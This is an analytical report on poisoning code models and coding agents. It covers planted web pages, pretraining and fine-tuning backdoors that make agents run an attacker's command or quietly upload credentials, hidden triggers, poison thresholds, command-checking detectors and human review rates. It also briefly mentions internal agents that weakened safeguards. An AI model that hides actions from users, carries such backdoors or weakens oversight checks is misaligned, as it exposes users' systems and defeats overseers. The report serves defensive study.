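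A poisoned document stops influencing new answers once someone removes it. Code Llama gave insecure answers 93% of the time with the planted examples and 29% of the time without them. The platforms took down all 157 skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* identified, which stopped new installations. But removing a document does not undo its earlier effects. Qu and colleagues got Codex to write settings files that redirect package downloads to an attacker's server, and these files stay in place after the agent has finished.

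If the assistant keeps a record of what it read, an investigator can also trace the cause by running the request again without the suspicious document and comparing the answers. Sometimes the answer contains a clue, such as a code comment saying that the recommended package is safer. A poisoned training file is harder to single out because its effect is spread across the weights. But finding the document doesn't always reveal who planted it. Forever Security had the AGENTS.md file but couldn't determine how it got onto the customer's computer.

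### When a planted page becomes training data

An assistant may find a poisoned page through a search, and a model developer may later collect the same page for training. The sources overlap heavily because search tools and training sets both draw on GitHub and Stack Overflow. ImportSnare reports that the datasets in its test databases closely match those used to train language models.

A planted manual that works well when a model retrieves it may still have little effect in training, because a model would probably learn nothing from one such manual among thousands about matplotlib.

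But if programmers publish the code that an assistant wrote from the planted page, retrieval can also produce the additional copies needed to poison a model through training. Once a model has learned the payload, it can suggest it even after the original page is deleted. None of these studies followed a planted page from retrieval into training, so how often this happens is unknown.

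## Coding agents with poisoned weights

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests whether text planted on the public web can later make a coding agent run an attacker's command. The command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's computer, which gives the attacker remote code execution. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the model only has to learn one fixed command.

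A coding agent with poisoned weights can run the attacker's command in the middle of a job, whereas insecure code from a model that only makes suggestions can't do any harm until a programmer accepts it. The trigger can also be somewhere the user never looks, such as a file the agent opens or the output of a tool. Malicious skills and repositories can make agents run commands too, but a user can delete them. An agent with poisoned weights can run the command even in a project that contains nothing malicious.

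### Declarations and demonstrations

The researchers tried two kinds of planted document. A demonstration is an invented chat transcript in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. A declaration links the trigger to the command in ordinary prose, as if stating a fact about a computer system. One example reads like a programmer's note on a routine change and mentions in passing that a certain setup step now runs the command.

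Demonstrations look more like what the agent will do, but the attacker has to guess the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's. The researchers wrote their demonstrations in 32 public templates and left out the one their own agent would use. Declarations need no template, and they are harder to filter out because the web is full of genuine manuals and forum answers that tell people which command to run.

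There were also two triggers. One was a string of ten Japanese full stops in an unusual form, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker would not need to plant anything after training.

### From web text to an agent's command

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the design of Qwen3. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages, and 0.1% of those tokens were poison. For declarations, the poison came to about 500,000 documents.

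All later training was clean. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples of shell commands, general requests and safe behaviour, then trained it to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and then used reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks.

They tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts and sampled 32 answers per prompt. The table shows how many prompts produced the attacker's command in at least one answer, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the share of individual answers that contained it.

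| Trigger and kind of document | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights | 4 billion weights, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, declarations | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| File path, demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, declarations | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers searched the answers for the command but did not run it. A language model reviewed a sample from the declaration-based models and judged that 98.5% of the commands for the path trigger and 93.7% of those for the rare string would have worked.

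They drew 32 answers because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But they repeated the same prompt, whereas a real agent would encounter it in different tasks. With a 1.8% chance per answer, an agent that encountered the rare string in 32 different tasks would have about a 44% chance of running the command at least once. The measured 10.5% is lower because a few prompts produced most of the malicious answers.

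Unpoisoned models never wrote the command. The poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of answers when the researchers removed the rare string from the test tasks, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary benchmarks. Testing a model straight after pretraining would have missed much of the problem. With the path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after clean fine-tuning, which taught the model to answer requests in the agent's format.

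The result for the path trigger is harder to interpret because the test prompts were requests to set up software, and downloading and running a script is a natural answer to such a request. One of the published examples even asks for a remote setup script. For the rare string, the researchers excluded download and installation requests, so some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the difference in requests. They report no test that keeps the setup requests but changes the company name in the path, so it isn't clear how much the command depends on the word "anthropic".

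The agent was simple, too. It answered one request with one command, while the coding agents that programmers use work through many steps.

### Where the attack failed

Demonstrations did much worse than declarations. The researchers suggest that the model learns a way of responding from demonstrations, which later training on clean conversations easily overwrites, but learns something more like a fact from declarations, which the clean conversations never contradict. The declarations may also have done better because they were more varied, with 50 writing styles compared to 20 for the demonstrations.

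The attack also weakened sharply with fewer documents. The table shows some results for declarations, again with 32 answers per prompt. Each row is a single training run, and the percentages in brackets are shares of the training tokens.

| Model and training data | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Prompts that led to the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | About 500,000 (0.1%) | 20.0% |
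| 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | 50,000 (0.01%) | 0.8% |
| 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | 2,500 (0.0005%) | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | Rare string | 50,000 (0.025%) | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | File path | 2,500 (0.001%) | 0.0% |
| 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | File path | 250 (0.00005%) | 0.0% |

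At 0.0005%, the attack produced about 22 malicious answers out of 32,000, though the paper's abstract emphasizes that it still worked at this level. With 250 documents, it failed in all five runs.

The two runs with 50,000 poisoned documents don't fit the idea that only their number matters. The smaller model, which had less clean data, produced the command for 20.8% of prompts and the larger one for 0.8%. The share of poison may matter for this payload, or the difference may be due to chance, since results varied widely between repeated runs. With 0.1% poison and the path trigger, the success rate for the model with 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

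It is also uncertain whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the main experiment, success with declarations rose with model size for both triggers. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning. About 40% remained in a model with 65 million weights, compared with under 15% in one with 709 million. That poison taught models to prefer one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, so the two results may not conflict. Neither study tested models close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

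### What an outsider can reach

Pretraining matters because it is the stage most open to outsiders. Developers usually choose or produce their own fine-tuning data, but they collect pretraining data from the web, where anyone can publish.

Graf and colleagues used simulated comments to estimate how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up in a training set. In a sample of crawled pages, 3.4% had a comment section. About 72% of the simulated comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page.

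At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, and almost 400 million to get 500,000. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need roughly 6,000 comments for the first target and 13 million for the second. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so a declaration might not fit in one. An attacker could publish whole pages or repositories instead, but the estimate doesn't cover those.

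Some developers also rewrite web text with a language model before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. A declaration is more like a planted claim than like gibberish, but for the attack to work, the rewriting would also have to preserve the exact command.

Outsiders can sometimes poison fine-tuning data as well. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which developers collect training examples by letting a strong model browse websites and use tools. An attacker who controls one of those pages or tools can hide instructions in it that make the strong model leak the user's data, and the record of that session then becomes a training example for a smaller agent.

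In a customer-service test, 200 such records in a set of 4,000 (5%) made the smaller agent leak data in every task where the hidden instructions appeared again. In a web-browsing test, with 1,242 such records among about 54,000 (2.3%), the attack succeeded 91.7% of the time. Without the poisoned training, the hidden instructions had worked 17% and 41% of the time, respectively. Neither test used a coding agent, but developers of code models also train on agent records, as NVIDIA did.

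### Hidden commands in a published model

An attacker who publishes a model can skip the crawlers and filters. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned Qwen3 agents with 4 and 8 billion weights to behave normally until the date in their instructions reached 2026. From then on, each agent ran the command the user needed and a second one that uploaded the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. A real attacker would choose a date late enough for people to have tested and trusted the model.

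The researchers made the training data from 3,181 conversations about software tasks. Each conversation had a benign version with an earlier year and a poisoned version with the year 2026 and the upload added. The researchers then tested the poisoned agents on new requests, taking one answer per request. The agents ran the upload at least 99.6% of the time when the year was 2026 and at most 0.6% of the time when it was earlier. In 95% to 97% of the triggered cases, the upload appeared alongside the correct command.

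None of the replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed an unpoisoned model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The poisoned agents had learned to leave it out because the researchers had inserted the upload into ordinary conversations without changing the replies that followed. A user who reads only the agent's summary would see no sign of the theft.

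Benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned versions of the larger model averaged within a point of the original across 18 benchmarks. The smaller model lost about six points, but fine-tuning it on the benign conversations alone lowered its score even more.

### The number of poisoned examples

Pallakonda and colleagues trained the 4-billion-weight model 161 times to find out how many poisoned examples the attack needs, each time using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model ran the upload for at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, and installation became common from about 1,000.

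Even with 2,000 examples, the attack did not work reliably. In four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, the upload appeared for 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7% of triggered requests. The final training losses were almost identical, so a developer who had unknowingly trained on the poison could not have told from the loss whether the backdoor worked.

The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the data. The best evidence is that small numbers of poisoned examples failed to install the backdoor even when they made up nearly half the data. But the share was also related to success in these runs. None of the 18 runs with less than 15% poisoned data installed the backdoor, while all four with more than 65% did.

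The benign examples kept the behaviour hidden, as the good examples did in Schuster and colleagues' targeted attacks. With 3,000 poisoned conversations and 800 benign ones, a model that ignores the date and always adds the upload would match 79% of the examples. With 1,000 poisoned and 3,000 benign conversations, such a model would match only 25%, so it has to use the date to fit the examples well.

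When benign examples matched or outnumbered poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. In the runs with just 795 benign examples, the median model with an installed backdoor ran the upload for 94% of untriggered requests, which almost any test would reveal. Clean data thus helps this attacker by keeping the backdoor hidden, although in clean-prompt poisoning it competes with the payload.

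Boisvert and colleagues found lower thresholds when they added poisoned records directly to an agent's fine-tuning data. The table lists their results alongside the others.

| Study | Payload | Not enough | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | A fixed command | 250 documents (0%) | About 500,000 documents (10.5% or 92.7%, depending on the trigger) |
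| Pallakonda and colleagues | A hidden upload | Fewer than 750 examples | Often about 1,000 examples |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | Leaking user data | 40 examples (0%) | 100 examples (97.1%) |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | Leaking user data | Fewer than 225 examples (0%) | 454 examples (99.1%) |

The payload explains part of the difference between 250 and 1,000. Gibberish is easier to learn than a particular command in a format the software can run, and the SilentCall agents also had to complete the user's task as usual. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not show that so few documents could train a leading model to carry out complex data theft.

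The trigger can matter just as much. Souly and colleagues used a phrase that almost never appears in clean text. In SilentCall, every conversation had a date, so the model had to learn to treat one year differently from six others. In Boisvert and colleagues' web test, at a poisoning rate of 5%, a natural-sounding trigger worked 98.2% of the time, while a random string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time.

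The training method probably contributed too. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, while Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, which may be one reason their attack needed only 100 examples. Both groups measured the backdoor straight after training on the poison, as Souly and colleagues did in their main experiment. In the pretraining attack on agents, the backdoor had to survive several stages of clean training before it was measured. No study has used the same payload, trigger and measure of success at both stages, so the figures don't establish whether pretraining or fine-tuning needs more poison.

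### Checking commands before they run

The SilentCall attack does no harm until the agent issues the upload command, so Pallakonda and colleagues built a detector that checks each command before it runs. A small classifier with 66 million weights labels the command safe, worrying or critical in about 4 milliseconds. If the label is critical, a language model with 2 billion weights checks the conversation for a user request that justifies the command.

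The classifier alone caught every malicious command but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding the language model cut false alarms to 1.73% without missing any malicious commands. At that rate, an agent that runs 300 legitimate commands a day would trigger about five false alarms. The checks added an average of about half a second per command.

The 100% detection rate comes from 3,181 copies of a single payload in different conversations. That payload was also easy to recognise because it uploaded to a storage location with "exfil", short for exfiltration, in its name. An attacker would choose a less obvious name. When the researchers used a smaller language model for the second check, it approved two of the uploads because the user was asking about credentials for the same kind of cloud storage.

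The evaluation covered only shell commands, so it does not show whether the detector would flag an agent writing an insecure template call into a file.

### Kerkoporta

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned models on multi-step tasks inside the agent software that programmers use. Their attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it, but cannot control who downloads it or which agent software they run. The trigger is a made-up keyword in the name or contents of a file that the agent reads. The payloads deleted the user's working files, sent the user's commands to the attacker, or opened the computer to remote control.

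The researchers poisoned Qwen3.5 models that have 4 and 9 billion weights. They tested the models on ordinary tasks in five open-source projects that were not in the training data, with 20 runs per project, and counted an attack as successful only if the command had its intended effect. With about 600 poisoned examples and 2,400 clean ones, average success was between 32.7% and 63.4%, depending on the model and payload. With about 1,200 poisoned examples, it was between 84.1% and 94.8%. On tasks similar to the training data, it was at least 85.9% with either number of poisoned examples, so testing only on those tasks would have greatly overstated how reliable the attack with 600 examples was.

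The models had learned from agent runs in Claude Code, and the attack worked less reliably in other software. In one comparison, the two models succeeded in 97% and 91% of cases in Claude Code, 74% and 77% in an open-source agent called Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers also made a version that worked only when a particular Claude Code tool was available. In Pi, the keyword never triggered this version's payload, so testing there with the right keyword would probably have missed the backdoor. The larger model produced the payload in 2% of the Pi runs without the keyword.

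Poisoning made the models worse at ordinary programming. The researchers report that a short period of reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss and left the backdoor in place. The reported recovery fits the smaller model, which scored 42.9% on SWE-bench Verified before poisoning, 38.1% after it and 40.9% after reinforcement learning. It doesn't fit the larger model, which fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and scored 47.3% after reinforcement learning, although much of its loss came from running out of time. The poisoned models also mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning, where an attentive user might notice it.

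### Planting data or distributing weights

An outsider who plants web text has to write it without knowing the model's size, chat template or later training, and can't test the result until the model is released. The wide variation between training runs is therefore a serious problem for them. But a successful attack could reach a model from a company that people already trust, and the outsider wouldn't have to persuade anyone to install it.

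The same variation hardly matters to an attacker who distributes altered weights, because they can train the model several times, measure how often the payload appears with and without the trigger, and publish only the best version. Pallakonda and colleagues needed about 25 minutes on four graphics processors to fine-tune their smaller model. The attacker could attract users by repackaging a popular model in a compressed form that runs on ordinary computers, since many people download such versions from someone other than the original developer.

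The 99.6% success rate in SilentCall therefore shows what a distributor can do. The best evidence of what an outsider can do is a 92.7% success rate, which took about 500,000 documents planted in the pretraining data of a model far smaller than commercial ones. The payload in that attack was a fixed command. The paper did not test whether pretraining poison could make an agent write security holes suited to each project it edits, which would be harder to spot than an unexpected download. It also did not test whether the agent would tell the user about the command, so only attacks by distributors have shown an agent hiding what it did.

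## Why code is an attractive target, and what counts against it

Code models are more tempting targets for poisoning than most language models because their output runs on computers, one model writes code for many projects, and code can contain a security hole and still work. The danger depends on whether anyone examines the code, and coding agents are changing how often people do.

### Insecure code that works

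Planted code takes effect when a computer runs it, even if nobody has read it, whereas a false claim planted in a chatbot does harm only if a reader believes it.

One poisoned model could also affect many projects. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 238 people, mostly computer science students. Of the 132 who used tools that write code from a description, 121 (92%) used ChatGPT. A popular package reaches many projects too, but everyone who installs it gets the same files, so a registry can withdraw them and a scanner can look for exact copies. A poisoned model writes the flaw slightly differently each time, and withdrawing the model does not remove the code it has already written.

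Ordinary tests offer little protection. In a laboratory study by Oh and colleagues, 30 developers each wrote three short programs. Of the 90 programs, 89 did what they were supposed to do, but 62 of those had at least one of the security weaknesses the researchers checked for.

### What developers accept

The developers in the laboratory study were professionals from three companies, with an average of ten years' experience, and 12 of them worked mainly in security. One program had to encrypt social security numbers, another had to look up students in a database, and the third had to find a website's IP address with a system command. Ten developers had a tool that wrote code from an English description, ten had one that completed what they were typing, and ten had no AI tool.

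Both tools ran on a version of CodeGen with 6.1 billion weights, which the researchers had poisoned using TrojanPuzzle. The triggers were terms that participants could hardly avoid, such as `subprocess`, the Python module that the instructions told them to use. The researchers did not reveal that the tools were poisoned. The table shows how many developers had each weakness in their programs and, in brackets, how many of them took it from the poisoned tool. It leaves out one encryption program that did not work.

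| Weakness | Tool that writes code | Tool that completes code | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Developers accepted the planted weakness in 33 of 40 cases when the tool wrote whole snippets, but in only 13 of 40 when it completed code as they typed. Those with the completion tool usually searched the web first, and the tool made no suggestions when they pasted in what they had found. Developers who start by asking a chatbot or an agent are more like those whose tool wrote whole snippets.

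The attack made no difference for SQL injection, because nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote vulnerable code anyway. The count of programs vulnerable to command injection may be slightly too low. One of the three programs counted as secure blocked only two special characters, so an attacker could still have used a semicolon, which separates commands on Linux.

Security experience didn't clearly help. None of the eight security specialists who had a tool used a safe encryption key, and one said there was no time to think about security. General distrust of AI didn't seem to help much either. In the survey, only 12% said they often trusted tools that write whole snippets, compared with 51% who often or always trusted completion tools, yet the snippet tools did more damage in the laboratory. The survey and laboratory study involved different people, but the reason may be that survey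 respondents distrusted the tools because the code might not work, and only three mentioned security.

The study has no group with a clean AI tool, so it can't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of using a code generator at all. The small CodeBreaker study made that comparison and found no significant difference in how often people accepted insecure code. The participants were also doing unfamiliar tasks for $12 and probably took less care than they would with their employer's software.

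### Who reviews what agents write

A second person may still catch the flaw before it goes into the project. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61.4%, and their figures imply that a human took part in reviewing only 15.9%.

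People reviewed human-written code only slightly more often. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a human took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the people's. Some developers may have read changes without leaving a record. About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% of those on people's.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked only at merged pull requests, which are those that projects had accepted into their code. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% towards 14%, the usual share for human-written ones. This is encouraging, but the reviewer was often the person who had set the agent to work. That person was the only one to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests,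 while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer.

A recorded review is also weak evidence that anyone read the code carefully. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 288 of 364 merged agent pull requests (79.1%) showed no back-and-forth with a reviewer and no changes made by one.

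Sometimes the reviewer is an agent using a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this at Bashi AI, a startup where Manji leads a three-person engineering team. The company required someone other than the author to approve every change. Over two weeks in October, 71 of 263 merges (27%) had only approvals that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded these approvals as ordinary ones. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which.

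An AI reviewer might spot a planted flaw that a hurried person would miss. But *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined a sample of 98 closed pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, and found that for 12 of the 13 tools, less than 60% of the comments were useful on average.

### Longer work, fewer interruptions

Agents now work without help for long stretches, during which nobody follows their work line by line. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to finish a programming task that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

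OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how the company's research staff use agents. Before June, agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI published a follow-up in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may be due to researchers giving agents different work. Someone who redirects a stuck agent may never read its code, so human help doesn't amount to a security check.

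Agents can also ask permission before they run commands, but people usually say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic therefore now replaces most of them with an automatic check by default on many of its plans. The software company Hyrax describes a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic check caught 937 (89%). People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 requests.

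Removing the human from this step may therefore make agents safer, at least against plainly dangerous commands. The test doesn't show that either people or the automatic check would notice an insecure template call that an agent writes into a file.

### Code that returns to the training data

Developers train models on public code, and agents now write some of that code, so a flaw that a poisoned model writes could help poison later models.

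Whether the flaw spreads or dies out depends partly on how models select their output. Suppose 40% of the training code for some task contains the payload. A model that reproduces those proportions would include the payload in about 40% of the code it writes for that task. But models often favour the most likely continuation, and a model that does so would mostly write the safe version, making the payload rarer in new code. If the share were 60%, the same tendency would make the payload more common. The loop is therefore more likely to entrench a flaw that already appears in most code for a task than to spread a rare one.

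For a backdoor, the new code would also have to include the trigger. An import line would naturally appear next to the payload, but a strange phrase from someone's prompt would not.

### Software that builds AI systems

Poisoning can do more harm when agents write the software that trains and tests other models. In January, OpenAI's researchers used agents most for research and infrastructure code. According to Manji, Anthropic reports that it merges over 30,000 changes a day. A hidden flaw in this kind of software could let an attacker steal a model, tamper with its training data or disable a check that would have revealed the poisoning.

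Agents already have enough access to do such damage. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI report from October about two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The article doesn't attribute this to poisoning, but a poisoned agent with the same access could also weaken safeguards.

An attacker would find it hard to use a poisoned code model to corrupt its successor through the training software it writes. They would have to poison a model that an AI company uses internally, and the payload would have to work in private code they have never seen. A general weakness, such as skipped certificate checks, is more likely to work than sabotage of one particular test. Nobody seems to have tested whether such an attack is possible.

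### The case against

Defenders can automatically check code in ways they can't check prose. A scanner can search a million files for Jinja2 templates rendered without escaping, but no program can reliably tell whether an essay is misleading. Once someone discovers a planted weakness, they can write a rule to find it in other projects. Disguised payloads are harder to detect this way, but the disguises that defeated GPT-4 mostly fail against newer models.

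Library designers can also set safe defaults, so that developers don't face the choice that the attacker exploits. In the study by Oh and colleagues, eight of the ten developers who had no AI tool avoided command injection without thinking about it, because Python turns the dangerous option off by default. A poisoned model has to turn that option on explicitly, which a scanner can detect.

Planting training data is a slow and imprecise attack. The attacker doesn't know whether a model developer will collect the data, when the model will be released, or who will use it. In the 2020 experiments, poisoning aimed at one project also affected many others. By the time a flaw reaches a useful target, the developer may have replaced the model.

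The evidence also comes mostly from small models that researchers fine-tuned themselves, including the one in Oh and colleagues' study. Tran and colleagues attacked larger models, but they controlled all the fine-tuning. None of this establishes that an outsider could make a leading company's model write a security hole of the outsider's choosing.

Perhaps the best reason to doubt that attackers will poison code-generation models is that they have easier methods. The security company StepSecurity describes an attack in 2026 that began when someone used a stolen publishing token to upload malware directly to PyPI. On June 5, the attacker used the same contributor's account to add files to one of Microsoft's GitHub repositories. Those files ran malicious code as soon as a developer opened the folder in an AI coding tool or an editor. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub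 Repos to Steal Credentials* identifies the malware as a worm called Miasma.

Poisoning makes more sense for a patient attacker, such as an intelligence agency, than for most criminals. A thief who wants passwords quickly has no reason to wait for a developer to train a model on poisoned code. But an insecure function that looks like an honest mistake could stay in a product for years, whereas GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours of the June attack.

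An attacker can also avoid having to poison a training set by persuading people to install an editor extension, which can suggest whatever code the attacker chooses or steal their files. Oh and colleagues put the extension for their poisoned model on Microsoft's official marketplace, with a warning and with the model switched off for everyone outside the study.

### No confirmed case so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a model's weights so that a deployed assistant wrote vulnerable code. The known examples are demonstrations. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's research on how poisoned datasets and models can hijack coding agents. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that a researcher planted a backdoor in an open model for less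 than $100. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) covers a demonstration by the security company CertiK.

Some suspicious behaviour has no clear explanation. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. Code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. Ordinary training could explain the difference, as it could for the similar finding about DeepSeek-R1.

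The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that none exists. A planted security hole looks like the mistakes that unpoisoned models and people make every day, whereas malware that steals passwords leaves traces. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with those from people and found no type of weakness that was significantly more common in the agents' code overall. A crude attack that affected everyone might have shown up in this comparison, but one aimed at a single company or a rare library would not.

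### From requests to deployed flaws

A rough calculation shows where agents make the most difference. Suppose that a widely used model has already learned to suggest one particular weakness. The number of extra flaws in deployed software each month is then

flaws = R × p × c × m

where R is the number of relevant requests, p is how much the poisoning raises the payload rate, c is the share of payloads that end up in the project, and m is the share that review fails to stop. Every input below is an assumption.

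| Factor | Assistant in an editor | Coding agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant requests per month (R) | 100,000 (assumed) | 400,000 (assumed) | × 4 |
| Added payload rate (p) | 3% (assumed) | 3% (assumed) | None |
| Accepted into the project (c) | 33% (assumed) | 95% (assumed) | × 2.9 |
| Missed in review (m) | 85% (assumed) | 92% (assumed) | × 1.1 |
| Extra flaws per month | About 840 | About 10,500 | × 12.5 |

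The payload rate is close to the rough estimate for a single TrojanPuzzle suggestion. The editor's acceptance rate is based on the 13 of 40 cases in Oh and colleagues' study. The calculation assumes that people review 30% of changes in the editor case and 16% in the agent case, roughly the two rates that Duma and colleagues' data imply for agents' pull requests. It also assumes that half of those reviews catch the flaw. The fourfold rise in requests is a guess. OpenAI's figures show that agents can run for much longer than people work, but running time is a poor measure of how much code they produce.

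Under these assumptions, agents change the number of relevant requests more than any other factor. The loss of human review gets more attention but matters much less, because review already misses most flaws. Ending review of agents' code entirely could raise m only from 85% to 100%. The amount of code has no such limit, but acceptance cannot exceed 100%, and programmers who take whole snippets from a chatbot are already close to that, at 33 of 40 cases in the laboratory.

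The result is an upper estimate of the damage. Some of the code will never reach users, scanners will catch some of the flaws, and the attacker still has to find the rest before exploiting them. The calculation also assumes that the poisoning worked. If the chance of that were 1% (an illustrative figure), the expected number of extra flaws with agents would fall from 10,500 a month to 105. The payload rate is nearly as uncertain. It ranged from 0% to 77% of suggestions in Rubel and colleagues' tests, depending on the weakness and the model.

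## Finding poisoned data, models and output

Someone could catch a planted file or its effects at several points. The model's developer can filter the training data, a company that uses the model can test it, and a programmer can check the code the model writes. Filtering the data prevents the most damage, but it requires checking far more code, and usually only the developer can do it.

### Simple signs in the training data

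Schuster and colleagues checked whether obvious signs would reveal their own attack. The 800 or more poisoned files contained about 180,000 lines of code, and only 1.5% of repositories were that big. But a developer who dropped all repositories of this size would lose about 42% of the training code. The attacker could also spread the files over several repositories to avoid such a filter.

Researchers tested whether the poisoned files in the targeted attacks resembled the target's code. A plagiarism detector matched an average of 42 lines between the target's files and the poisoned files, compared with 46 lines between the target's files and randomly chosen ones. Searching the training data for the text that identifies a target would probably work better, but the model's developer would have to repeat the search for every company or project that might be a target, and many of them keep their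 code private.

### Outliers inside the model

A model's layers turn the text of a file into long lists of numbers called representations. Two defences borrowed from image recognition use these representations to look for poisoned files. Both require the developer to train a model on the suspect data first.

Activation clustering takes the representation of each file from the model's last layer, compresses it to ten numbers, and sorts the files into two groups by similarity. The defender then treats one group as poisoned. Spectral signatures use the direction in which the representations vary most. If R(x) is the representation of file x, R̄ is the average representation, and v is that direction, the file's outlier score is ((R(x) − R̄) · v)². The defender removes the files with the highest scores. The idea is that poisoned files teach the model something unusual, so their representations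 should all shift the same way.

Schuster and colleagues tested both defences against their own attacks and calibrated them using the attacker's files, which gave the defender a big advantage. The table shows how much of the poison each defence found and how many clean files it wrongly flagged.

| Model and insecure option | Attack | Clustering: poison found | Clustering: clean files flagged | Spectral: poison found | Spectral: clean files flagged |
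|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | Untargeted | 86.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | Untargeted | 75.0% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2, ECB | Targeted | 92.3% | 41.2% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | Targeted | 73.0% | 42.9% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Pythia, ECB | Untargeted | 100.0% | 87.5% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | Untargeted | 100.0% | 33.6% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| Pythia, ECB | Targeted | 100.0% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 50.1% |
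| Pythia, SSLv3 | Targeted | 99.7% | 44.5% | 100.0% | 17.8% |

Spectral signatures did no better in any of the GPT-2 tests than a random filter, which would flag equal shares of the poisoned and clean files. Even in their best result, the developer would have to throw away more than a sixth of the clean data. The insecure option is a single line in an otherwise ordinary file, so it probably has little effect on the representation of the whole file.

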